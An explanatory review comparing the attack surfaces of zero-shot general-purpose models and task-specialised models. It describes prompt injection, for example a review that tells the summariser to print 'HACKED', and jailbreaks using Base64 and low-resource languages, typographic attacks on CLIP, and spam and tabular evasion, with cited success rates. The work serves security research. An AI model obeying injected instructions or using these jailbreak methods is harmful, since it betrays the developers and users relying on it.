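# The attack surface of general-purpose models used without task fine-tuning

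## What is being compared, and what counts as a larger attack surface?

Developers who need a machine-learning model for one job, such as summarising a product's customer reviews, can either write an instruction for a general-purpose model or train a model for that job alone. *Jatmo* (Piet, Alrashed and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a single-task defence, writes the usual arrangement as M(P + D), where a general model M receives the developer's instruction P joined to the data D, here the reviews. Its alternative is F(D), where a model F that can only summarise reviews receives only the reviews.

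The developer writes P once and keeps it in the source code, while D changes all the time and anyone with a customer account can add to it. An attacker who posts a review therefore controls part of what either model reads. We need to define some terms before we can measure whether M(P + D) gives that attacker more to exploit than F(D).

### The two kinds of model

A large language model begins as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text from a huge amount of raw internet writing. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a base model to carry out requests written in its input. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), developers usually train the base model on a small, high-quality set of example answers, then apply reinforcement learning guided by human preferences. Most safety training, which teaches a model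 to refuse certain requests, also happens in these later stages.

A generalist model is trained on broad data to handle many tasks. Chat models are the familiar example, but the term also covers CLIP, which matches images with captions, and TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables. Zero-shot use means applying such a model to a task without updating its weights on examples of that task. Task fine-tuning updates the weights on examples of the one task the model will perform, producing a specialised model. A model trained from scratch for one task or domain is also specialised.

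### Where the term comes from

The term "attack surface" comes from software security. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing wanted to know whether one release of Windows was safer than another. They counted opportunities for attack, such as open network sockets, weak access controls and enabled guest accounts. They didn't count known bugs, because that omits undiscovered bugs and gives trivial and disastrous ones the same weight. They sorted the opportunities by the processes and data an attacker could use, the channels leading to them, and the access rights governing them. The measure is relative and ranks two systems that face the same attackers in the same environment, and preferably do similar work.

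Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, thought that simply counting a system's resources was misleading. A routine that runs with full administrator rights is more useful to an attacker than one without them, so they weighted each resource by the damage it allows divided by the effort of reaching it. They also warned that a large surface means an attacker will probably need less effort, and do more damage, with whatever flaws exist, not that there are many flaws. NIST's current glossary entry defines *attack surface* as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data.

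A model's attack surface is all the ways an attacker can send input to the system and all the harmful results that input could cause. Harmful results are part of the definition because the two review summarisers both receive customer text through a text box, so counting channels would rate them equal even though the text can have different effects in each. Howard and colleagues also included programs that can interpret data as commands, such as browsers and scripting engines, since a malicious file does nothing until something runs it. An instruction-tuned model is loosely analogous because it can interpret ordinary prose as commands, but it follows a stray instruction only some of the time, while a scripting engine runs every valid command.

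### Three attacks

An evasion attack is a change to an input that makes a model give a wrong answer on its own task. Suppose the shop also uses the model to label reviews as positive or negative. A seller carries out an evasion attack by rewording a complaint until the model labels it positive, even though any human reader would still see a complaint. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Attackers can make one without any mathematics. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers looked through 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring.

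In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts an instruction in the data a model processes, and the model follows it. In an example from Piet and colleagues, one of the product reviews a model is summarizing contains a notice that the task has changed and an instruction to print only the word "HACKED". The model complies, and the shop's product page shows "HACKED" instead of a summary. A competitor could use the same method to make the page falsely state that every customer hated the product.

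In a jailbreak, a user's input gets a model to do what its safety training was meant to prevent. If a developer has trained a chat model not to swear, a user might get it to swear by asking for lines for a foul-mouthed parrot. The attacker in this case is the user, whereas an injected review is an attack by a third party, and NIST points out that the user is often the victim.

### A wrong answer or a different task

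*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines prompt injection in terms of two tasks. The target task is the one the user wants done, the injected task is the one the attacker chooses, and the attack works if the application does the injected task instead. The injected task can be the same kind of task as the target or a different kind. For example, a spammer might want a spam filter to label spam as "non-spam", or to summarise a long document.

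The two goals call for different protection. "Non-spam" is a wrong answer on the assigned task, and any model that can perform the task can also get it wrong. Summarising a document is a different task, which a classifier with two possible outputs cannot perform whatever the input, so narrowing a model can prevent only this kind of switch. Piet and colleagues make a similar distinction. They do not count a spoiled summary as a successful injection unless the model also did what the attacker asked, and they do not offer their single-task models as a defence against adversarial examples.

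Some attacks fall into both categories. Liu and colleagues describe a hiring tool that asks a model whether an applicant has three years' experience with a certain programming library. The applicant adds an instruction to answer "yes", hidden as white text on a white page. The method is prompt injection, but the outcome is a wrong answer that a purpose-built yes/no classifier could also give, perhaps to a résumé stuffed with the right keywords. Using a model that can't follow instructions would prevent the injection, but applicants could still get a false "yes" in other ways. Likewise, a competitor who cannot hijack the review summariser can still post ten fake complaints, and an accurate summary will include them.

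### How attackers find an input that works

The comparison depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send queries and read the replies. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the attack on one model and uses it against another. Transfer matters for generalist models in particular because many applications may run on the same model, and a flaw in it can reach all of them. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence under test. Defences that have faced only ready-made attacks have a poor record. NIST cites work by Tramèr and colleagues that got around 13 of them with adaptive attacks.

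White-box access lets an attacker calculate which changes to an input would raise the model's error. Training a network relies on gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would alter the error. The same calculation can be applied to the pixels of an image to find the direction in which changing each one would raise the error, and the attacker then moves each pixel a small step in that direction.

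Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* why such small steps suffice. A linear model multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size $m$, and the attacker shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by $\epsilon m n$. No input moves by more than $\epsilon$, but the change in the total grows with the number of inputs, and images have many. They tested this on a simple classifier trained only to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misread 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of altered ones, though people could still read the digits. Few models have a narrower task, so narrowness alone evidently does not protect a model against evasion.

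Text is less convenient to attack because words are discrete and cannot be changed by small amounts. Attackers instead search for substitutions and insertions that preserve the text's meaning.

The main defence against evasion is adversarial training: training on attacked inputs so that the model learns to answer them correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it in one formula, which for a training set of $N$ examples comes to this:

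$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

$x_i$ is a training input, $y_i$ is its correct answer, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $L$ measures the error. The attacker adds a change $\delta_i$ from a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes, such as those that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the allowed change that increases the error most. The outer minimum is the training, a search for weights that keep the average error low even under that change. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it by taking repeated gradient steps and bringing the change back into $\mathcal{S}$ after each one.

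Adversarial training protects only against the changes in $\mathcal{S}$. For images, a limit on pixel changes is at least a reasonable start, but it is much less clear what set of allowed changes would describe a hostile product review. According to NIST, adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on clean data, and it requires a lot of computation.

### What the numbers measure

Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs that an attacker has altered within a stated limit. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, Mądry and colleagues' network reached 46% against white-box attack and 64% against the weaker black-box and transfer attacks. These results have long been surpassed, but they show that the same network's robust accuracy can differ by 18 points depending on the type of attack.

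The usual measure for chat models is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons of these rates often do not support the conclusions people draw from them. They require first that the two rates estimate comparable quantities; a drug trial, for example, should not compare two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. They also require that each rate validly measure its quantity, which depends heavily on the judge (the person, text-matching rule or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded).

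The rule for counting attempts can affect a comparison more than anything else. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent try scores about 63% if at least one success in a hundred tries counts. Comparing a specialised classifier's robust accuracy with a chat model's attack success rate is an even worse mismatch, because the two figures describe different kinds of attack.

### Three parts of a larger surface

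"Larger" can refer to the number of goals an attacker can pursue, how often attacks on each goal succeed, or how much harm a successful attack does. Generalist chat models start with more attacker goals than predictive models. NIST lists three aims for attackers of predictive models: disrupting the service, corrupting its output and extracting private information. For generative models it adds misuse, in which the attacker gets the system to produce output its owner has forbidden.

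More goals need not mean more expected harm, however. The numbers in this table are invented, and the harm points are arbitrary units.

| Attacker's goal | Harm per success | Success rate, generalist model | Success rate, specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a favourable summary for a bad product | 2 points | 10% | 40% |
| Put text of the attacker's choice on the page | 4 points | 5% | out of reach |
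| Reveal the developer's instruction | 1 point | 10% | out of reach |

If an attacker tries each goal once, the expected harm is the sum of each goal's success rate times its harm. That is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5 points for the generalist model and 0.8 for the specialised model. The generalist model exposes three goals instead of one but has lower expected harm because the shared attack succeeds against it less often.

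Suppose the shop also lets the generalist model issue refunds. If an attack on that power succeeds 5% of the time and does 60 points of damage, it adds 3 points and brings the total to 3.5. The increase comes entirely from the new permission, since the model has not changed. This is the argument for least privilege, the practice of withholding any permission the job does not need.

The sum also has a weakness, because real attackers do not spread their attempts evenly. For a seller who wants just the favourable summary, only the top row of the table matters, and in that row the specialised model is four times as exposed.

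### What "fine-tuned versus zero-shot" mixes together

A study that compares a fine-tuned model with a zero-shot one may vary five things at once, and any of them could produce the result.

The most visible difference between general-purpose and specialised models is size, since the specialised model is often far smaller. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean inputs, which favours the larger model. But greater size seems to be a disadvantage for privacy, as NIST reports that larger models are more prone to reproducing their training data exactly.

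The training data differ too. Developers of generalist models collect text from the open web, where an attacker can plant material, for example by buying a web domain that a published dataset lists as a source. A task dataset may be private and carefully checked, or it may consist of customer submissions, some of them written by attackers.

Instruction tuning is probably the easiest of the five to overlook, because a results table could label a model "fine-tuned" whether or not it was instruction-tuned first. Piet and colleagues fine-tune a base model that never learned to follow instructions. They expect the same procedure to fail on an instruction-tuned model, because it would already be able to interpret many other tasks.

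Safety training complicates any count of jailbreaks, because a model can be jailbroken only if it has been trained to refuse something. Under a strict definition, a model without safety training has a jailbreak rate of zero, whether it is incapable of a harmful act or performs it for anyone who asks.

A model's permissions come from the system around it. If a chat assistant that can send email does more harm under attack than a classifier that returns a label, the ability to send email may account for the whole difference. A cleaner test would take two copies of one base model, instruction-tune only one, fine-tune both on the same reviews, and allow both to return only text.

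## Does accepting a wider range of inputs give attackers more to work with?

An attacker can write a hostile product review in English or Zulu, encode it as random-looking characters, or put it in a photograph as handwriting. A small classifier that has only processed English reviews can't interpret most of these, while a large chat model can often understand them all. One argument is that this breadth makes a model more vulnerable, because each form of input it understands is another form an attack can take. The opposing argument is that a model trained on many forms is harder to confuse by changing the form.

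### Safety training covers less than pretraining

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) named the problem "mismatched generalization". Pretraining covers far more varied text than safety training does, and it gives the model abilities that nobody set out to teach. If a harmful request arrives in a form that only pretraining covered, the model can understand it but has not learned to refuse it.

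Their main example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. They tested 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. GPT-4 answered 3% of them when they were written in plain English and 34% under an attack that used Base64. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3% in both cases because it couldn't read the encoding well enough for the attack to work, not because it was more careful. 91% of its replies to the encoded requests were confused or off topic.

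GPT-3.5 Turbo understood fewer forms of input, which blocked some attacks, but it wasn't safer overall. One popular role-play attack worked on 97% of the requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4. With both models, at least one of Wei and colleagues' attacks worked on each of the 32 requests.

Those models are long out of date, and Base64 is common on the web, so it may have appeared often in pretraining data. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Li, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) instead used an artificial code that replaces each letter with another according to a fixed table. GPT-4.1 mini initially understood none of it, scoring zero on coded maths problems and giving no harmful answers to coded requests. After fine-tuning on coded text, it solved 88% of the maths problems, but its rate of harmful answers was 74.3% in code, compared with 13.3%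 in plain English.

That fine-tuning data included 10% harmful examples, which makes the GPT-4.1 mini result hard to interpret. The results for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet are easier to interpret because Li and colleagues taught them the code with examples in the prompt, without changing their weights. Harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43% for Gemini and from 0% to 12% for Claude. The size of the increase evidently depends a lot on the developer's safety training.

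### Languages

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated 385 harmful requests into 18 languages and sent them to three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B answered about 8% of the requests in languages with abundant training data, such as English and Spanish, and over 70% on average in languages with less. It answered 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba, but only 15% in Hindi.

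Changing the script mattered too. When Ifebi and colleagues rewrote Korean phonetically in Latin letters, Llama answered 99% of the requests. But unusual input doesn't always help the attacker. The same procedure cut the success rate to zero on the other two models for Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic, which already use Latin letters.

They counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, which probably inflates the figures for the rarest languages. They also trained simple classifiers to detect harmful requests from the models' internal activations. These worked well for most languages, including several in which the models often failed to refuse, so the activations contained information about the harm even when the models didn't refuse. For Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers did little better than guessing in the later layers. A model whose activations don't separate harmful requests in Yoruba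 from harmless ones may process those requests too poorly to give harmful help.

*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested commercial models with conversations in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Automated attacks succeeded 59.8% of the time on average, and human testers 75.8%. Marx and Dunaiski attribute the difference to poor machine translation. That fits the idea that a jailbreak works only if the prompt is intelligible to the model, although the human testers may also have been more persuasive.

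A classifier must label even the inputs it can't interpret, so failing to understand them doesn't protect it. A spam filter that works only in English may well pass a Zulu message on to someone who reads Zulu. Wei and colleagues raise a similar problem with the filters that guard chat models, which can't flag a harmful request written in Base64 if they can't decode it.

### How a written label changes CLIP's answer

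CLIP has two parts. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector $v$, a long list of numbers, and a text encoder turns each candidate label $c$ into a vector $t_c$ of the same length. Training on pictures with captions pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. To classify a picture, CLIP picks the label whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as the picture's:

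$$\hat{c}=\arg\max_{c}\;\frac{v\cdot t_c}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t_c\rVert}$$

The caption of a shop-front photograph may well repeat the name on the sign, so an image encoder that can read the sign will match the caption better. CLIP can therefore learn to read without being taught it as a separate task. The drawback is that the encoder's output $v$ mixes what the picture shows with the meaning of any text in it.

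In a typographic attack, the attacker adds a misleading word to the scene. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clock beside a note with the word "taxi" on it. The word moves $v$ towards the vector for "taxi", and the model gives "taxi" 87.6% and "clock" 12.4%. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights or any calculation.

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) traced how the word gets into $v$. The image encoder divides a picture into patches and gathers information from them into one summary vector. A few attention heads, components that move information between positions, carry written words from the patches to the summary. These heads are in the second half of the network. Switching them off, about a tenth of all heads or fewer, raised accuracy on mislabelled pictures by up to 22 points on one standard test and lowered it on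 ordinary pictures by less than one point.

OpenAI first described the attack in 2021, two months after it announced CLIP. Its paper *Multimodal neurons* shows that adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog makes CLIP call it a piggy bank. OpenAI believed that earlier vision systems did not have this weakness. A classifier trained from scratch on sorted photographs has no text encoder and usually does not learn to connect the letters of "taxi" with taxis. It would treat a yellow note with "taxi" written on it as a yellow square. The note could still cause an error if it covered part of the object, or if most taxis in the training photographs carried a sign with that word.

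A controlled experiment supports this explanation. In *Less is More*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP models of the same design for the same number of steps, with and without the roughly 40% of training pictures that contained text. On photographs with a wrong category name written on them, the model trained on all the pictures got 35.73% right and the model trained without text got 68.78%. Accuracy on unaltered photographs rose slightly, from 68.66% to 70.77%. The filtered model was still general-purpose in zero-shot use, so a developer can largely remove this weakness without specialising the model, although the model loses its ability to read.

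Greater general ability can also reduce the problem. Westerhoff and colleagues took 1,162 photographs of objects next to handwritten sticky notes and found that 99 CLIP-style models lost 26 points of accuracy on average. One of OpenAI's CLIP models fell from 99% to 34%. GPT-4o lost under 3 points and Claude Sonnet 4 about 8, even though both can read the notes. Two versions of LLaVA, an open chat model that accepts pictures, use the same image encoder as that OpenAI model. The version with 13 billion parameters lost 41 points, and the one with 34 billion lost 14. A larger language model can apparently make better use of an image vector that contains both the object and the word.

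The test favours the attacker in one respect, because the model can only choose between the object and the word on the note. A note that says "taxi" is less of a threat if the developer's list of labels doesn't include "taxi". Still, researchers worked on the problem throughout 2026. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) improves several larger vision-language models by suppressing the parts of their CLIP encoders responsible for the vulnerability, and *Not What You Asked For* (2026) applies the attack to household robots.

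### The argument that breadth helps

CLIP is also the standard example used to argue that breadth makes a model more robust. According to OpenAI, it matched the ordinary performance of ResNet-50, an older image classifier, and beat existing systems on some of the hardest test sets, which include sketches, cartoons and statues of familiar objects. OpenAI also found a unit in the model that responds to a photograph of a spider, a drawing of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". A model that represents all of these alike will often recognise an object after a change of style that would cause a narrower classifier to fail.

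The same unit also helps explain why written labels fool CLIP. The abstraction that lets CLIP recognise a sketch also makes it treat a written word as evidence of the object. Sketches and cartoons are not attacks, because nobody chose them to cause an error. Three theoretical studies, each under narrow assumptions, address whether breadth helps against an attacker who searches for the worst possible change.

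### More data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses an artificial problem with two classes. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, scattered around a fixed pattern in one class and around its negative in the other. Entries in the pattern have a size of about 1, while the noise can be around $d^{1/4}$, or 10 when $d$ is 10,000. One number gives almost no information about the class, but thousands together are enough to identify it.

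A simple learner can average its training examples, after reversing the sign of those from the opposite class, and use the result as its weights. One example is enough for 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs. But weights from one example are mostly noise, with a typical size of $d^{1/4}$. An attacker who shifts every input number by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction moves the weighted total by about $\epsilon\, d\, d^{1/4}$, through the same build-up of small shifts that Goodfellow and colleagues described. The true pattern contributes only about $d$. Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so the learner withstands the attack when, leaving out constants,

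$$\frac{\epsilon\, d^{1/4}}{\sqrt{n}}<1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n>\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}.$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better on this problem. For a fixed $\epsilon$, the data needed for robust accuracy grows with $\sqrt{d}$, even where one example is enough for ordinary accuracy. They saw a similar gap with real photographs. An adversarially trained network correctly classified all its CIFAR10 training images, even under attack, but only 47% of attacked images it hadn't seen.

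Generalists train on far more data, but this may not give them the advantage the theorem seems to imply, because the theorem is about examples of the task itself, and a billion web pictures of other things may not substitute for them. It also covers only small, bounded changes to each input number, so it doesn't apply to translations or sticky notes. The result also depends on the details of the problem. In a second version, where every input number is either +1 or −1, a simple thresholding step removes the need for extra data.

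### Larger models

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, connect robustness with size. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a model's output per unit of change in its input. A high constant means that some small change to an input can alter the answer a lot. For a model $f$ with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ training examples of dimension $d$, they prove that, apart from constants and logarithms,

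$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\ge\;\frac{g}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise in the correct answers and $g$ is how far the training error falls below it. With 10,000 examples of dimension 100, the square root equals 10 for a model with 10,000 parameters and 1 for a model with a million.

The proof assumes that the training answers contain some noise, that no parameter is enormous, and that the inputs are spread roughly like points on a high-dimensional sphere, or like a mixture of such groups. A developer can avoid the bound by stopping training before the model fits the noise, but not by distilling a large model into a small one. Bubeck and Sellke speculated that a robust model for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, might need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

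The bound rules out a smooth fit by a small model but doesn't guarantee that a large model will be smooth. It also doesn't clearly favour generalists, because $n$ counts all the training examples. A generalist with a thousand times the parameters and a thousand times the data has the same ratio of $n$ to $p$ as the specialised model. A language model that goes through most of its training text only once may also never fit it below the noise level, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the assumption about how the inputs spread out and shows that, with extremely many examples relative to the dimension, no model of any size can smoothly fit the worst kinds of data.

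### More tasks

The most direct claim that breadth protects comes from Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*. They studied vision networks with one shared body and a separate output for each task, such as labelling regions and estimating depth. An attacker who wants to spoil all $M$ tasks follows the average of their gradients. If the gradients are unrelated, they partly cancel, and vulnerability falls as $1/\sqrt{M}$. If every pair has correlation $\rho$, their formula becomes

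$$\text{vulnerability}\;\propto\;\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)\rho}{M}}$$

Four unrelated tasks halve the vulnerability, while four tasks with a correlation of 0.5 reduce it by only about a fifth.

Most attackers want just one wrong answer, in which case nothing cancels out. Mao and colleagues tested this case using 110 networks that each learned a main task and one extra task. The extra task improved performance under attack in 90 of them, and the average relative improvement over all 110 was about 10%. The absolute gains could be tiny. On street scenes, a strong attack cut one network's score for labelling regions from 48.6 to about 10, compared with about 11 when the network had also learned an extra task.

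Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues disputed the general claim in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (2022). They found that adding tasks blindly gives "a false sense of robustness", and that the effect depends on which tasks the developer adds. Neither group studied a pretrained general-purpose model. A chat model produces all its answers through one text output, and its tasks are whatever users ask for, so the formula is at best a loose analogy.

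### What each argument predicts

Suppose a tester sends harmful requests in English, Zulu and Base64 to a chat model and to a summariser trained from scratch on English reviews. Under mismatched generalization, the chat model should comply most often in forms that it understands well but that its safety training barely covered. The summariser should produce nothing useful to the attacker in any of the three forms. But a narrow model should be more vulnerable than the chat model if the attacker only wants a wrong label. For example, a narrow English classifier should do worse on Zulu spam, because the label it assigns has little to do with the message's content.

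CLIP should lose far more accuracy than a classifier trained from scratch on photographs when objects have sticky notes with words on them. A fine-tuned CLIP model's accuracy is harder to predict, because fine-tuning starts with the attention heads that carry information about written words. If the test uses sketches of the same objects instead of sticky notes, CLIP should be more accurate than the classifier trained from scratch.

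The theory predicts that a model with more examples of the task and more parameters per training example will better resist small pixel changes, provided it was trained to be robust. It gives no reason to expect that a generalist trained only for ordinary accuracy will resist these changes better than a specialised model with adversarial training. Training on extra tasks should make little difference to an attack on one task, and could make it slightly easier or slightly harder.

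## Which kind of model is easier to evade in spam, fraud and forecasting?

Spam filters, credit models and forecasters return labels, loan decisions and numbers, so an attacker has little to gain from them except a wrong answer. Evasion therefore matters more here than jailbreaks. Which kind of model is easier to evade depends on the domain. Even without fine-tuning, language models resist simple disguises of spam far better than small text classifiers do. On tables of loans, web links and hospital patients, the most robust specialised model does much better than the generalists, but several other specialised models do worse than the generalists. In forecasting, the same attack had very different effects on six generalists.

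### Disguised spam

*SpaLLM-Guard* (Salman and Basta, 2025) compared language models as filters for spam text messages. The test set had 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages. In zero-shot use, each model received only a description of the task and the two possible labels.

No model met the study's minimum standard zero-shot, which was an error rate below 5% on both spam and legitimate messages. GPT-4 flagged only 0.2% of legitimate messages but missed 14.3% of spam. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, missed only 1.6% of spam but flagged 52.6% of legitimate messages. Fine-tuning on the remaining 57,000 messages helped a lot. It raised the accuracy of Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, from 87.4% to 98.6%, with both error rates below 2%.

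Salman and Basta built their attacks by editing 300 spam messages so that people could still read them. Some edits changed one character in each typical spam word or put a space inside it. Others were invisible to the reader, such as adding non-printing characters or substituting identical-looking letters from another alphabet. They assumed the attacker has only black-box access.

| Model | Unedited spam caught, zero-shot | Edited spam caught, zero-shot | Edited spam caught, fine-tuned |
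|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 98.7–99.7% | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.9% | 94.9–98.5% | 97.2–98.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.9% | 96.4–98.2% | 96.4–98.2% |
| Mixtral | 95.9% | 95.9–99.5% | 97.4–100% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.9% | 94.9–97.0% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 89.3% | 81.6–94.9% | not tested |

The ranges cover the different kinds of edit. Most edits made no difference or made the spam easier to catch, perhaps because legitimate senders rarely write that way. DeepSeek was the exception and did worst on invisible and reordered characters. Fine-tuning improved Mixtral's worst result by 1.5 points, or about five messages out of 300, but did not improve the smaller Llama's.

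These numbers probably overstate the models' performance. The edited set contains only spam, so a filter that labelled everything as spam would score 100%, and Llama 2 70B was somewhat biased towards that label. The 300 messages also look unrepresentative. GPT-4 missed 14.3% of spam in the main test but only 1.3% of these messages before any editing. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, although Salman and Basta describe the messages as a random draw from the same spam.

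The edits were also ready-made, so they were an easier test than a spammer who keeps rewording one message until it gets through. None of them used prompt injection, the one attack that works on a chat model used as a filter but not on an ordinary classifier.

Still, the contrast with small classifiers is large. Salman and Basta cite earlier work in which every narrow spam detector tested lost more than 40 points of accuracy under the same kinds of edit. They included support vector machines and random forests, standard methods that predate modern language models, and classifiers built on BERT, an early and much smaller language model. In another study they cite, BERT-based classifiers lost 14 points to invisible edits.

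A likely reason is that a small classifier learns which words go with spam, and a word with a space in the middle no longer matches. A large language model is pretrained on text with many misspellings. If that is right, the protection comes from broad pretraining, and fine-tuning doesn't remove it. Specialisation alone doesn't explain the difference, because the BERT-based classifiers and the fine-tuned Mixtral were both specialised.

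### New spam

New spam messages can also get past a filter even when spammers haven't searched for its weak points. Salman and Basta trained several models on a standard collection of text messages released in 2012 and tested them on spam reported between 2020 and 2023. A support vector machine with 99.7% accuracy on the old collection caught only 7.2% of the new spam. The best of the five small models caught 29.2%.

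Mixtral, fine-tuned on the same older messages, caught 81.1% of the new spam and flagged 0.3% of legitimate messages. Adding five recent spam messages to its prompt raised the detection rate to 92.8%. Pretraining may have given Mixtral an unfair advantage, because the model came out in late 2023 and its training data could have included online warnings about the same scams. A developer would still benefit from that knowledge. Being able to add new examples without retraining also helps against attackers who change tactics every few weeks.

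### Rewritten scams

Rewriting the whole message is a more demanding disguise. *Scam Shield* (Chang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) studied scams that a language model had reworded to sound professional and neutral while keeping the actual offer. It fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 20,000 messages divided evenly between ordinary scams, rewritten scams and legitimate messages. The fine-tuning trained only 8.4 million added parameters, 0.1% of the model. The study compared the result with general models that received a few worked examples in the prompt.

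| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, examples in prompt | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, examples in prompt | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, examples in prompt | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.73 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are scams, and recall is the share of scams that the model flags. Only recall matters to a scammer. By that measure, the fine-tuned Llama was no harder to evade than Claude 3 Haiku, since both missed 18% of scams, though Llama raised far fewer false alarms. Fine-tuning did make Llama harder to evade, since it had missed 27% of scams before.

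Chang and colleagues note that the comparison is uneven because they fine-tuned only Llama. The fine-tuned model had also trained on thousands of scams rewritten in much the same way as the test messages, so much of its gain may come from this training. Results for k-nearest neighbours, a very simple method that labels a message by looking up the most similar training messages, support this explanation. It reached 0.86 on the adversarial data, almost as high as the fine-tuned Llama. A scammer with a new style of rewriting might evade both models more often.

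Their best system, at 0.90 accuracy and 0.85 recall, uses four small classifiers to classify each message first and the fine-tuned Llama only when they disagree. This cut the average time per message from 1.91 seconds to 0.83, but a scam that all four small classifiers label as legitimate never reaches the language model.

The general models in both studies date from 2023 and 2024 and are several generations old. Their zero-shot results are a poor guide to how a current model would do, particularly on rewritten scams, where detection requires some understanding of what the sender wants. The comparison between small classifiers and large pretrained models is less likely to have reversed.

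### How TabPFN and TabICL predict

Fraud and credit decisions usually rely on tables, with one row per customer and one column per fact. The standard specialised tool is XGBoost, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. TabPFN and TabICL are general-purpose models for tables. A developer gives the model labelled rows, called the context, and a new row, and it predicts the new row's label in one pass without changing its weights. Both models were pretrained on synthetic tables, so attackers have had no opportunity to plant material in that data, whereas they can plant it on the open web.

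Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, worked out what these models do with the context. The second version of TabPFN behaves roughly like k-nearest neighbours, except that it has learned its own notion of similarity. At the tenth of its 12 layers, it gives each context row $i$ a weight $a_i(x)$ that depends on the new row $x$, and the weights add up to 1. The predicted probability of a class $c$ is close to the total weight of the context rows with that label:

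$$p(c\mid x)\;\approx\sum_{i\,:\,y_i=c} a_i(x)$$

If TabPFN assesses a loan application by giving weights of 0.6 and 0.3 to two loans that went unpaid and 0.1 to one that was repaid, the predicted chance of default is about 90%. The real weights are often more lopsided, with the most heavily weighted row receiving 0.925 on average. Across 49 datasets, this weighted vote had an average correlation of 0.89 with TabPFN's actual probabilities. When Biloš and colleagues forced the weights to be equal, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, the same as always predicting the most common class.

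TabICL instead converts each row into a vector, and its predictions are close to those of a rule that averages the vectors in each class and assigns a new row to the class with the nearest average. For the second version of TabICL, that rule alone was 85.4% accurate, compared with 86.4% for the full model.

To evade TabPFN, an attacker therefore has to change a loan application until it resembles loans that borrowers repaid. With TabICL, the attacker has to move the application closer to the average repaid loan.

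### Evading credit, phishing and hospital models

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked both generalists and seven specialised models on three datasets. LCLD contains loans from the company Lending Club, URL contains legitimate and phishing web links, and WIDS contains patients in intensive care. For a row $x$ with correct label $y$ and a model $h$ with context $C$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that increases the error most:

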